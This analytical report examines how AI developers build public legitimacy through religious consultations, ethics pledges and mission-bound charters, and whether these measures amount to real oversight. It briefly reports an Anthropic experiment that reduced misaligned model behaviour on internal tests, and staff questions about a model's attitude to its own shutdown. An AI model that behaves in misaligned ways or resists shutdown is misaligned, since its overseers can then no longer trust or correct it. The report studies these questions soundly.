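# How AI developers build public legitimacy, and what that does to oversight

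## What public legitimacy is, and what counts as oversight

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter of formal teaching) on artificial intelligence. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at its presentation in the Vatican. According to OSV News (2026), Olah asked religious communities, scholars and governments "to look closely" at AI, and called for "informed critics". Does such an appearance lead outsiders to scrutinise a company more closely, or does it make them less inclined to do so?

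Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. They need acceptance from customers, employees, investors and lawmakers, and they seek it in four main ways. They consult religious and moral authorities, as PBS News reported in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion* (2026). They adopt nonprofit charters or forms of ownership that commit directors to a stated mission as well as to profit. They set up ethics boards and advisory councils to comment on their research and products. They also make public pledges, including safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

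Each of these can win a company public legitimacy. Whether it also exposes the company to oversight is a separate question.

### Legitimacy as a perception

Most research on organisations uses the definition of legitimacy from the sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995): "a generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" within "some socially constructed system of norms, values ...". The perception is general, so one angry customer does not destroy an organisation's legitimacy. The standards belong to a particular society, so conduct that is legitimate in one country may be unacceptable in another.

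Suchman distinguished three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a software firm accepts a frontier developer because its model writes usable code and saves the firm money. Moral legitimacy rests on approval of the developer's conduct, as when a parent who never uses chatbots thinks well of a company for refusing to market one to small children. Cognitive legitimacy rests on people understanding a thing and taking it for granted. An office worker gives a developer this kind of legitimacy by opening the AI assistant in a word processor every morning without ever wondering who decided to put it there. The four strategies aim mostly at moral legitimacy, because a useful product can earn the pragmatic kind and habit supplies the cognitive kind.

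Legitimacy is easy to confuse with reputation, status, trust and legality. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, a handbook chapter that Suchman co-wrote, advise against the word "desirable" in the 1995 definition because it blurs legitimacy with reputation and status. Reputation is how favourably people regard an organisation, while status concerns honour and the group it belongs to. People can find a company arrogant and its products second-rate and still accept that it has a right to exist. Trusting a company means relying on it where one cannot check, and someone may think a developer's business entirely proper without believing its account of its own safety tests. If no law covers a model's release, the release is legal, but many people may still think it wrong.

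Legitimacy affects how closely others oversee an organisation, according to the handbook chapter. Deephouse and colleagues describe four states an organisation can be in. It is accepted when people take it for granted, proper when someone has recently examined and approved it, debated when people actively disagree about it, and illegitimate when society thinks it should change radically or close. In their example, shoppers accept an old food company, while state inspectors check it regularly and judge it proper. If its products cause a listeria outbreak, it becomes debated. They consider the company's legitimacy less secure with the state, which inspects it, than with shoppers, who don't. They summarise earlier research as finding that legitimate organisations have great freedom to act as they choose, whereas others watch a debated organisation closely and restrict what it may do.

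A company therefore has reason to prefer acceptance to inspection even when it has nothing to hide. But oversight can also build legitimacy. People often accept an organisation because a state agency or some other influential body has examined it, so a developer that passes a demanding inspection gains standing. The difficulty is that other things, such as ties to well-regarded organisations, can produce the same relaxed acceptance even when nobody has examined the developer. Deephouse and colleagues cite research on "legitimacy spillover", in which the public judges an international scheme such as the United Nations Global Compact by its feelings about the organisations affiliated with it. They also cite studies of non-profits in Toronto in which endorsements and ties to other organisations raised survival rates.

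What a company must do to recover lost legitimacy depends on the complaint. Deephouse and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, distinguish performance challenges, which accuse an organisation of failing at its mission, from value challenges, which dispute the mission itself. A critic who complains that a developer skipped promised tests is making a performance challenge, which better testing would answer. It would not satisfy a critic who makes a value challenge by objecting to anyone building such models.

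### Being thought legitimate and deserving it

If legitimacy is only a perception, a company could acquire it by advertising. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), the political theorist David Beetham raised this objection to the German sociologist Max Weber, who had equated legitimacy with people's belief in it. Weber's view would imply that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because of poor public relations, not because of anything wrong with their system of rule.

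Beetham proposed that power is legitimate when people's beliefs can justify it, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. In his example, British society believed elections should represent voters, but the electoral rules had come to produce parliaments that diverged more and more from the votes cast. The system's legitimacy was weakening even though nobody's beliefs had changed, and it had begun to weaken before the public acknowledged it.

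Beetham set three conditions, and each contributes to legitimacy:

- The powerful acquire and use their power according to established rules.
- Beliefs that the powerful and the subordinate share can justify those rules, including a belief that the arrangement serves a general interest.
- The subordinate have shown consent through some recognised act, such as voting, swearing an oath or signing a contract.

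Beetham wrote mainly about states, but his conditions apply fairly well to companies. A frontier developer that obeys the law meets the rule condition. Shared justification is harder, because people disagree about whether rapid AI development serves the general interest. Consent is harder still, because the model affects people who never agreed to anything, such as translators who lose work to it, as well as customers who accepted the terms of service.

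Beetham observed that the powerful can show acts of consent to third parties as confirmation of their position. A society's conventions determine who may consent for whom, and in individualist cultures one adult can consent for others only as their representative. So a bishop or philosopher who advises a developer can speak for themselves and perhaps for an institution, but hardly for everyone the product affects.

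Opinion polls can measure whether the public thinks a company is legitimate, but judging whether it deserves that view requires looking at the rules, the company's conduct and the consent.

### Decoupling and ethics washing

An organisation's conduct is hard to observe, partly because its formal policy may have little to do with its daily work. Sociologists call a lasting gap between the two decoupling. In the classic account, *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt the departments, professions and procedures that society considers proper, and gain legitimacy and resources from having them, whether or not the work improves. A firm puts up No Smoking signs even if it doesn't enforce them, because it would look negligent without them. It employs economists whose analyses may go unread, because the analyses reassure investors and, after a failure,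 help managers show that they followed a prudent procedure.

Structures that an organisation borrows from outside often fit its daily work badly. Close inspection would expose the misfit, so managers delegate to professionals, keep goals vague, avoid data on results and treat inspection as a ceremony. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, treat patients but try to ignore information on cure rates. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies help this gap persist by accepting credentials and vague goals at face value, since a relationship of confidence is more stable than one of constant checking.

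Meyer and Rowan placed organisations on a scale by how easily anyone can judge what they produce. A buyer or a government can inspect a car and reject it, but a high school graduate is much harder to discredit. The safety of an AI model seems closer to the graduate, because a model that has caused no disaster may be safe or may have avoided one by luck. Their theory therefore predicts that decoupling is likely in AI safety work. The 1977 article cannot confirm this prediction, because it is theoretical, draws heavily on schools and hospitals, and proposes studies for others to run. Meyer and Rowan also took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall.

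Unlike decoupling, which is a descriptive term, "ethics washing" is an accusation that a company displays ethical concern to gain credit or avoid rules while its conduct stays the same. The term is modelled on "greenwashing". Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, searched an academic database and found only 20 English-language documents that used the term, 15 of which defined it. The definitions share a pattern in which an organisation signals a commitment to ethics that does not match its intentions or its behaviour. A company that behaves badly but never mentions ethics is therefore not ethics washing.

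Definitions based on intention are hard to apply, because it is unclear what evidence could refute a charge of bad motive. If a developer sets up an ethics board with no budget, a critic might call it window dressing. If the developer then gives the board staff and money, the critic can reply that a shrewd company would pay for better window dressing. If every possible action confirms the bad motive, we learn nothing about this company from the charge. The standard defence has the same fault, since an executive's assurance that the company cares deeply about safety is also compatible with any conduct.

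Biddle and colleagues avoid the problem by defining ethics washing by behaviour, as signalling a commitment without acting in ways that sufficiently match it. They do this because outsiders can only assess what they can observe, not because they object to talk of motives. To assess an ethics office, they look at its power within the company. An office has power only if it controls decisions or resources that other departments depend on, so that abolishing it would cause real disruption.

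This definition seems better, but Biddle and colleagues do not say how close a match is sufficient, and companies and critics will disagree about that. A vague signal, such as a promise to act responsibly, is also very hard to contradict because it rules out almost nothing. If a company instead promises to run a named test before each release, others can see if it fails to do so.

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied what OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025. Of 424 articles on the company's website, 16 used the word "ethics" or a variant, and 11 of those used it only once. "Safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. Wilfley and colleagues interpret this as a narrowing of the company's public language towards safety and risk. They connect it with research on ethics washing, in which a company uses ethics to improve its reputation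 without being held to it. The counts show that the vocabulary changed, but showing ethics washing would require comparing what the company published about itself with what it did. A company that talks about safety rather than ethics still sends a signal that outsiders can check.

### Why sincerity does not settle effect

Suppose that someone could read the minds of a company's founders. The effect on oversight would still be an open question.

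A sincere measure can weaken scrutiny. Founders who want moral advice might appoint thoughtful people to a council, listen to them and sometimes change course. A legislator who had planned hearings on the company might then drop them after learning that serious people are already working on the problem, even though nobody has deceived anyone. Biddle and colleagues allow for something close to this when they observe that a merely symbolic ethics office may contain well-intentioned people who make thoughtful recommendations. Meyer and Rowan wrote that the confidence ceremony generates is "in no way fraudulent". A structure that its own staff believe in is likely to reassure outsiders more than one they privately mock.

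A measure adopted for cynical reasons can also strengthen scrutiny. A company might publish a safety framework only to quiet the press, but if the document names particular tests, an employee can point to one the company skipped, a journalist can ask for the results, and a lawmaker can copy the text into a bill. Beetham similarly observed that acts of consent create obligations even when people perform them purely out of self-interest. Meyer and Rowan noticed a similar effect inside organisations, where staff who take part in displays of commitment also commit themselves to making things work out of public view.

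Motive does help with prediction, because a company that means its promise is more likely to keep it when doing so goes against its interests. Observers therefore look for costly signals, which are acts that an insincere company would lose too much by imitating. But evidence of motive is usually ambiguous. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026) reports that Olah considered withdrawing Anthropic from the Vatican launch after reading the pope's position on AI. Readers could take this as evidence that the company was anxious about its image or that it took part despite its doubts. Neither interpretation gives people outside Anthropic more information about its work.

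### Four questions about oversight

Oversight is scrutiny of a company by people it does not control, who can learn what it does and ensure that their findings have consequences. Four questions help distinguish it from consultation, advice and publicity.

Whether outside review of a company counts as oversight depends on what the reviewers can see, who chooses and pays them, whether they may publish, and what must happen if they object. Reviewers who see only what the company selects can judge only that selection. A company that can decline to renew their contract has leverage over them, even if they have strong character. Lawmakers, courts and customers cannot act on findings that stay inside the company. If the company may carry on as before when reviewers object, they are only advisers.

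Two invented cases illustrate the questions. In one, a developer hires a moral philosopher to advise on a new model, and she signs a confidentiality agreement. In the other, a statute gives a government inspector the power to enter the developer's offices and demand its records.

| | Paid adviser | Statutory inspector |
|---|---|---|
| What can the outsiders see? | Whatever the company chooses to show her | Any record or system that the statute covers |
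| Who chooses and pays them? | The company, which can end the contract | A public agency, from public money |
| May they publish? | Only with the company's permission | Yes, apart from trade secrets |
| What must happen if they object? | Nothing | The company must correct the fault or stop, unless a court overrules the inspector |

The adviser may still do a great deal of good. She might see an unreleased model months before any official knows it exists, engineers may talk to her more freely than to an inspector, and the company may take her advice. But her findings have no force unless the company allows it. Modest amendments to her contract would change that. A fixed term would make her less dependent on the company, and a right to publish would let other people act on her findings even if the company owed her no response. The four answers therefore can't be added into a score, because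 an outsider who sees less but may publish can prompt an investigation, which one with full access who is forbidden to speak cannot do.

The inspector can fail too. The statute may predate the systems that matter, or the agency may have no staff who understand them. The agency may also come to serve the industry it is meant to govern (regulatory capture). Deephouse and colleagues mention in a footnote that some prominent and reputable organisations may receive only pro forma scrutiny, so that official approval reflects their taken-for-granted standing more than careful assessment. In that case, legitimacy weakens oversight that the law already provides, because the inspector has every power in the table but sees no reason to use them.

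### Political and legal preemption

Legitimacy can also affect whether lawmakers create an inspector at all. "Preemption" has two senses here. Political preemption is voluntary action that prevents a law by reducing the demand for it. In legal preemption, a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules, as when US federal law overrides state law.

Suppose a state legislature is considering a bill that would require outside audits of AI models. If developers announce their own audits and legislators conclude that the bill is unnecessary, the developers have preempted it politically. The legislators can still revive the bill next year, perhaps after a scandal. If Congress instead passes a statute that forbids states to regulate AI audits, it has preempted the bill legally, and the state's voters cannot have their audit law however much they want it.

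Legal preemption is also easier to document than political preemption, because it is written in a text that anyone can read, though courts may argue over its reach. Political preemption leaves only the absence of a law, so anyone who alleges it has to show that the law would otherwise have passed. Biddle and colleagues list forestalling regulation among the things a symbolic ethics office might do, but a company may hope for that result and not get it. Experiments on public opinion can test whether people who hear about a voluntary measure then want regulation less, but they cannot show what a legislature would have done. A developer can also pursue both kinds of preemption together by citing its voluntary audits as a reason for Congress to override the states.

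## Consulting religious and moral authorities

A company that invites a theologian to its offices may want advice, endorsement or both. With advice, the theologian tells engineers something they had not considered, and the exchange can stay private. An endorsement shows a community that a person or institution with moral standing there approves of the company, or of something the company has done. Unlike oversight, neither advice nor endorsement constrains the company.

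Endorsements often involve no written praise. A bishop who signs a declaration beside a chief executive, or shakes hands with one in front of cameras, gives churchgoers a reason to think the company respectable. How much they learn from this depends on what the bishop knows. Auditors can tell investors about the accounts they have read, but a bishop who has spent two days talking to researchers can mainly tell a congregation what those researchers are like. Advisers can also endorse a company unintentionally, for example by attending a private meeting to give advice and later telling a reporter that the staff were sincere.

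### Anthropic's meetings in 2026

The Associated Press reported in May 2026 that Anthropic has courted faith leaders more assertively than any other frontier developer, at least in public. Much of the advice Anthropic seeks is about its chatbot, Claude, and Claude's "constitution", a 29,000-word document on the values and behaviour the company wants Claude to have. Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote the constitution with other employees and consulted outside experts.

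In late March 2026 Anthropic hosted about 15 Christian leaders from Catholic and Protestant churches, universities and business at its headquarters for two days of discussions and a private dinner with senior researchers. Four of the guests described the event for The Washington Post's *Can a chatbot have a soul?* (2026). Anthropic's staff asked them how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk of harming themselves, and what attitude it should take to its own shutdown. The group also discussed whether a chatbot could be a "child of God". The guests described discussions about Claude's character, but none about how Anthropic decides when to release a model or whom to sell it to.

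Anthropic chose the guests, partly through personal contacts. According to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, Greg Cootsona, who runs AI and Faith, received an invitation by e-mail. His organisation advises technology companies on ethics. Brian Patrick Green, who teaches AI ethics at Santa Clara University, heard through a friend of a friend after Anthropic asked around for names.

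Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame who attended one of the meetings, told the Associated Press that staff first explained their models "in layman's terms". The guests then gave feedback on questions ranging from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot for reading lessons. Another guest, who spoke anonymously, told The Washington Post that the group spent most of its discussion time with the interpretability team, which studies how the models work internally. That team had recently published a paper suggesting that systems like Claude may have "functional emotions". Some staff did not want to rule out that they owed moral duties to what they were creating, while others found that way of thinking unhelpful. Green said that AI sentience was not central to the meetings.

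A wider group met at Anthropic for two days in April. Jenna Nicholas, a venture capitalist and member of the Baha'i community, described the meeting in Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026). Rabbis, Buddhist teachers, ethicists and investors discussed what it means for people to flourish, and how Anthropic might train Claude to reduce loneliness instead of making it worse. One guest described writing "Take all the time that you need" to Claude, which replied with something close to gratitude. The room went quiet, and the moment stayed with Nicholas more than any other. But because Anthropic deliberately shapes Claude's character, a guest can learn little from a touching reply about whether the company behaves well.

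Scientific American also reports a late-April meeting with Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. People from the same faiths took part in an industry roundtable in New York on 30 April, so the magazine may be describing that event.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI*, published in May, describes conversations with more than 15 "religious and cross-cultural groups" but doesn't name them. The company wrote that it hoped the conversations might inform the constitution, the values it trains into Claude and the behaviours it tests for. It also wanted to tell the groups what it knew about frontier AI and what it thought society should do about the risks. That is normal in a dialogue, but it means the meetings also convey the company's policy views to people who lead congregations.

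The guests met under non-disclosure agreements, according to The News International's *Could AI be conscious?* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation published on 29 September. Companies commonly use such agreements to protect unreleased products. Green, Sullivan and Cootsona still spoke to reporters under their own names, and Nicholas published an essay. They mostly described the topics, the format and the mood. The more revealing details, such as the disagreement among staff over duties to Claude and the visible distress of some senior employees, came from the guest who insisted on anonymity. This made it easier for the public to learn that the guests were impressed than to learn what had impressed them.

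### The launch of *Magnifica humanitas*

The Vatican event in May differed from these meetings because the Church, not the company, hosted it and wrote the text. Pope Leo XIV signed the encyclical on 15 May 2026 and released it ten days later, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The signing fell on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labour and capital. The new letter is about 40,000 words long and calls for AI to be "disarmed", which Scientific American explains as freeing it from the assumption that "technical power automatically confers the right to govern".

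The Vatican also published the speech that Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah gave at the launch (*Address by Christopher Olah*, 2026). Olah began by admitting that every frontier developer, including Anthropic, works under pressures that can conflict with doing the right thing: the need to make money, the race to stay at the front of research, geopolitics, and "pride and ambition". Olah argued that these incentives will influence people at a company however sincere they are, so the world needs critics who are not subject to them.

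Olah then asked the Church three questions. How can the world share the gains from AI, when a few wealthy countries develop it and it may displace workers everywhere? What would it look like for people and families to flourish once AI models are widespread? And what are the models themselves? On the last question, Olah said that researchers at Anthropic keep finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and added, "I don't know what that means".

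Olah's speech is unusually frank for a company founder, and it supports the argument that companies with good intentions still need outside scrutiny. An executive who has said in public that commercial pressure affects a company's judgement will find it harder to ask lawmakers to rely on that judgement. But Olah did not explain how the critics would do their work. He asked for people "who will tell the labs when we are failing", which they can do only if they know when a lab is failing. He offered them no records or access, and although he invited governments to look closely, he did not mention regulation. A ceremony is perhaps a poor occasion for announcing terms of access, but he was asking for criticism, which a company can accept or ignore.

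Four months later The New York Times published an investigation into what had happened in private. Olah had read an advance copy days before the launch and proposed pulling Anthropic out, according to Hale (2026), in *NYT*, a commentary that cites two participants who spoke to the newspaper. The pope's strong position against AI consciousness had alarmed him. The Catholic Herald says Olah decided to support the event despite the disagreement because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns. Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious* quotes the newspaper as reporting that Olah and his team, once at the Vatican, privately "lobbied the Pope's advisers" to take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously. These accounts all rely on the newspaper's investigation, so they do not corroborate one another.

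The pope kept the text. Leo had signed the letter ten days before the launch, and the Anthropic delegation probably reached Rome after that, so the advisers would have had to reopen a signed encyclical to give Olah what he wanted. This makes the decision less dramatic than Hale's account of the pope holding his ground. The episode is better evidence of the Church's independence when it drafted the letter, since it took a position that its guest from the industry strongly disliked.

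It is hard to tell whether Anthropic stood to benefit from the belief that Claude might be conscious. That belief could make the product more fascinating to customers, but it could also burden the company with duties towards Claude that its competitors do not accept. Whatever its motive, Anthropic was influencing the moral authority as well as being influenced by it.

People watching the launch in May saw the pope shake hands with Olah and heard Olah thank the Church for its work. Attentive listeners might have gathered from the third question that Olah considered the nature of AI models unsettled, but they could not have known from the speech that he had nearly stayed away or that his team was pressing the point in private. For four months, anyone who took the launch as a sign of agreement between the Church and the company had incomplete information.

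### The Rome Call and other companies' outreach

By then, the Vatican had been asking technology companies to commit to AI ethics for six years. The Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body, wrote the Rome Call for AI Ethics, and Microsoft and IBM signed it on 28 February 2020. The Holy See Press Office (2024) records that the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and an Italian government ministry also signed. Pope Francis later established a foundation to promote the document. Cisco signed in April 2024. In July of that year, leaders of eastern religions signed at a gathering in Hiroshima, where IBM (2024) reaffirmed its commitment. Qualcomm has also signed, and Salesforce signed on 27 October 2025.

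Signatories "commit to follow and comply with" six principles, according to the Rome Call website: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Tech Monitor describes the document as not legally binding. The principles are also difficult to apply. The one on transparency requires that AI systems "must be understandable to all", but Olah told the Vatican audience that AI models remain in important ways mysterious even to the people who train them. A literal reading of the principle therefore rules out the models behind today's chatbots, including those that Microsoft sells, while a looser reading might require only a clear user guide. The six principles do not settle which reading is right, and they include no test of whether a company has complied.

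IBM was open about wanting trust. In Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome*, IBM vice president John Kelly said that society would trust AI more when people see that it rests on "a foundation of ethics". There is nothing wrong with wanting trust, but people could see only a signature that day, and the Church has tended to praise companies when they sign. When Salesforce signed, Monsignor Pegoraro of the Pontifical Academy for Life said in a Holy See Press Office statement that such a company could build ethics into the "DNA" of AI. A company that is endorsed when it makes a promise gets much of the benefit before anyone can check whether it keeps that promise.

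Other developers have made contact less formally. The Associated Press reports that representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican, and that Microsoft has reached out vigorously to religious groups. OpenAI and Anthropic sent representatives to the New York roundtable on 30 April 2026, the first meeting of the Faith-AI Covenant project. The Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organised the roundtable, and Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh, Greek Orthodox and Mormon organisations took part.

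Joanna Shields, a former Google and Facebook executive who went into British politics and is now a partner in the Covenant project, told the Associated Press that its goal was a "set of norms or principles" that companies will abide by. A steering group is to oversee a plan for establishing, implementing and monitoring the Covenant after further roundtables around the world and a summit in Abu Dhabi, according to *Plans for global roundtables focus on moral boundaries of AI*. Monitoring would take the Covenant further than the Rome Call's six principles if the monitors can inspect the companies' work and publish what they find.

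Shields also said that "Regulation can't keep up with this". That is a sensible reason for people to start talking before lawmakers act. But a legislator could also take it as a reason not to act, and then a project that set out to restrain companies would contribute to political preemption.

### Criticisms and the participants' replies

Some of the Christians who attended the meetings in March wondered at first whether Anthropic was looking for political allies, Green told The Washington Post. Allies would have been useful because the company had clashed with the Pentagon over limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Trump administration had barred government departments and contractors from using its technology. But all four participants who spoke to the newspaper came away believing that Anthropic sincerely wanted outside views. Sullivan said that a year earlier she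 would not have called it a company that cares about religious ethics.

This testimony deserves some weight, especially when it comes from people who arrived with doubts. Sullivan had also talked to other technology companies, and found Anthropic's engagement with religion more rigorous. But the testimony comes from only four of the 15 people in the group, and people who accept a company's invitation probably view it more favorably than those who decline or never receive one. Anthropic says it has met people with a cross-section of political beliefs, but it does not list them, so outsiders cannot check how many were critics of the company.

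Green rejects the charge of ethics washing, arguing that religious thinkers would quickly spot a fake and that the company would struggle to recover from the backlash. In effect, this treats the meetings as a signal that an insincere company could not safely send. The argument is fairly convincing for the people in the room, since curiosity is difficult to fake for two days in front of experienced clergy, but less so for the company as a whole. The researchers who talk to theologians may be entirely sincere, while other people decide on prices, contracts and release dates under the pressures that Olah described in Rome.

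Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at the University of Oxford, doubts that executives' sincerity is worth investigating. She told Scientific American that it may make more sense to ask whether their actions are ethical, and to note what their business model rewards. She also worries about the religious tone of Silicon Valley, because religious feeling can encourage tribal loyalty and give leaders "more leverage to inspire obedience in followers". Brian Boyd works with faith groups for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. He told the Associated Press that there was "some aspect of PR" to the outreach, but also earnest questioning by some people in the companies and a moral obligation that they were recognising late.

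Several critics think the conversation starts too late. Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, objects that the companies take building the technology as given and ask only how to make it turn out well. Rumman Chowdhury, the US science envoy for AI under President Biden, calls the consultations a distraction at best. Anthropic can answer the narrower complaint that ethics arrives after design. It sought outside comments while writing the constitution, and it keeps training new models, so advice that comes too late for one version of Claude can influence the next. Baker's broader objection challenges the company's mission. In all the questions it lists for its advisers, such as which traits an AI should display and how its character can withstand pressure, Anthropic assumes that somebody will build the AI.

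Scholars of religion complain instead that companies misunderstand what they are asking for. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told the Associated Press that people conventionally think of religion as "a rule book". That picture suits faiths built on scripture, mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam, but fits poorly where doctrine, ritual and relationships matter more than a code of ethics. A developer that looks for moral principles to extract will therefore favour some traditions and distort others. Tomoko Masuzawa, a historian of the idea of "world religions", adds that the people who practised Hinduism and Buddhism did not regard them as clearly bounded traditions before European scholars arrived. Counting the religions a company has consulted relies on those boundaries.

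Keane's criticism applies most directly to OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that ChatGPT should reflect a "weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Moral views do not average well, because if one tradition forbids assisted dying and another permits it, neither holds a position halfway between them. Paolo Carozza, a legal scholar who sits on Meta's Oversight Board, fears that AI will homogenise traditions in this way. In his view, AI "just throws it all together", whereas traditions learn from one another organically over time.

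Anthropic has a better reply to this than OpenAI, although not a complete one. The company says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition and is asking how good character forms. As Green understands it, the company hopes to shape a disposition towards good behaviour because it cannot write a rule for every case. This avoids relying on a rule book, but religious communities form character through years of shared practice, and a model has no such community. The Catholic Herald reports that Olah was interested in how imitating the sacrament of confession might affect a model's understanding of itself. In Catholic teaching, confession requires a sinner who repents and a priest who can absolve. An engineer can copy the steps, but Keane and Carozza would ask whether anything is left of the practice without those people.

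### Whether the advice has changed anything

The best-documented result of the meetings is an experiment prompted by a session with scholars of neuroscience and character formation. The discussion kept returning to mentors, who can act as an external conscience for someone under pressure to betray their values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether a model could use something similar, so they gave Claude a tool it could call during a task to get a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to call it just before consequential actions, often noting its own conflict of interest. Anthropic reports that rates of misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests when the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision process.

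This is an example of advice informing a company. But the researchers had not yet worked out how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause, and the company announced an experiment, not a change to its product. The idea also suited Anthropic, which wants Claude to behave well, so the example does not show what happens when an adviser recommends something that would be expensive or slow the company down.

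Neither Anthropic nor any of the participants quoted here has named a release, a contract or a sale that the company changed because a religious adviser objected. The Associated Press reported that religious and ethics leaders helped with the constitution, but also found it unclear how far companies act on what faith leaders tell them. Green told Scientific American that everybody in his meeting was keen to listen, but that it was less clear what should happen to the advice afterwards. Anthropic's most expensive ethical stand of the year, its refusal to let the military use Claude without limits, began before the March summit, so the summit cannot have caused it.

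The four oversight questions help explain why. At the meetings, outsiders saw what staff chose to explain in lay terms. By comparison, Anthropic says evaluators from the nonprofit METR are getting "employee-like access" to assess how safe its systems are. The company selected its religious guests and could decline to invite them back. Under confidentiality agreements, the guests could talk about the meetings in general terms. Anthropic did not have to respond to their objections. Unlike a series of private conversations, even a standing ethics board usually has a published list of members and a mandate.

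The pope is in a stronger position on two of the questions, because Anthropic neither chooses nor pays him and he can publish whatever he likes to more than a billion Catholics. But the Vatican cannot order a company to delay a model or demand its test results, so an encyclical can draw only on what is public or what companies volunteer. Those who signed the Rome Call have at least made a promise that a customer or employee could compare with the signatories' conduct, although the principles are so broad that a breach is hard to prove.

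A developer could make such consultations more useful to outsiders without giving the participants any new powers. It could name the participants, let them publish their recommendations, and state beside each one what it did and why. Even if it rejected most of the recommendations, journalists, employees and lawmakers could still see which advice it had turned down and ask about it after something went wrong.

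## Nonprofit charters and mission-bound ownership

A company's founding documents legally bind its directors, unlike the recommendations of its advisers, so some developers have written a mission into them. The most important of these documents is the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which founders file with a state and which sets out the corporation's purpose. A court will enforce a charter only if someone with the right to sue asks it to, and the people the mission is meant to benefit usually don't have that right.

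### Who can enforce a mission

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its mission, and the state attorney general can sue them if they neglect it. Members of the public generally can't sue, because a mission to benefit everyone would give everyone a claim. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". California's attorney general also supervises charitable assets in that state, including those of nonprofits from other states. Both officials therefore act for people worldwide, though only voters in their own states elect them.

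A public benefit corporation has shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct and a stated public benefit. Delaware's statute gives directors wide latitude, since an informed and disinterested decision satisfies this duty unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the duty. They must own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

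*AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* (Marquis, 2025) calls such lawsuits "a hollow remedy" because the harms from AI are diffuse and long-term and fall mostly on people who own no shares. The shareholders who can sue are also the people most likely to gain when directors put profit first. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but it does not have to publish the report.

A stock market listing makes the duty easier to enforce. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the 2% stake a shareholder needed to sue would have cost about $30 billion, at the $1.5 trillion valuation given in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Now that the company is listed, a $2 million stake is enough, which is about 24,000 shares at the $83 offering price that Anthropic (2026) announced on 18 November. A charity or a group of worried employees could afford that, though they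 would still have to overcome the statute's lenient standard.

Trustees who can elect directors don't need a court to enforce the mission, because they can replace a director who neglects it. Anthropic says it created a trust of this kind because the public benefit form permits directors to consider the public but does not make them accountable to it. It is then difficult to find someone who will hold the trustees to their purpose.

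### OpenAI's promises and the 2023 board crisis

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

In 2018 OpenAI published the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles rather than a certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI warned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger might be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

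In its charter, OpenAI made a rare promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any rival that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. But OpenAI itself decides whether a rival meets these conditions, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. It could therefore keep competing without clearly breaking its promise.

OpenAI needed more money than donors were giving, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for those in the first round, and any profit above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. A cap that high has no effect unless the company becomes extraordinarily successful, but OpenAI was planning for that possibility.

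The nonprofit's board used its power on 17 November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and no court overruled it. It lost because the staff could leave and take most of the company's value with them. A charter that sets out who appoints the chief executive can't make employees stay and work for whoever is appointed.

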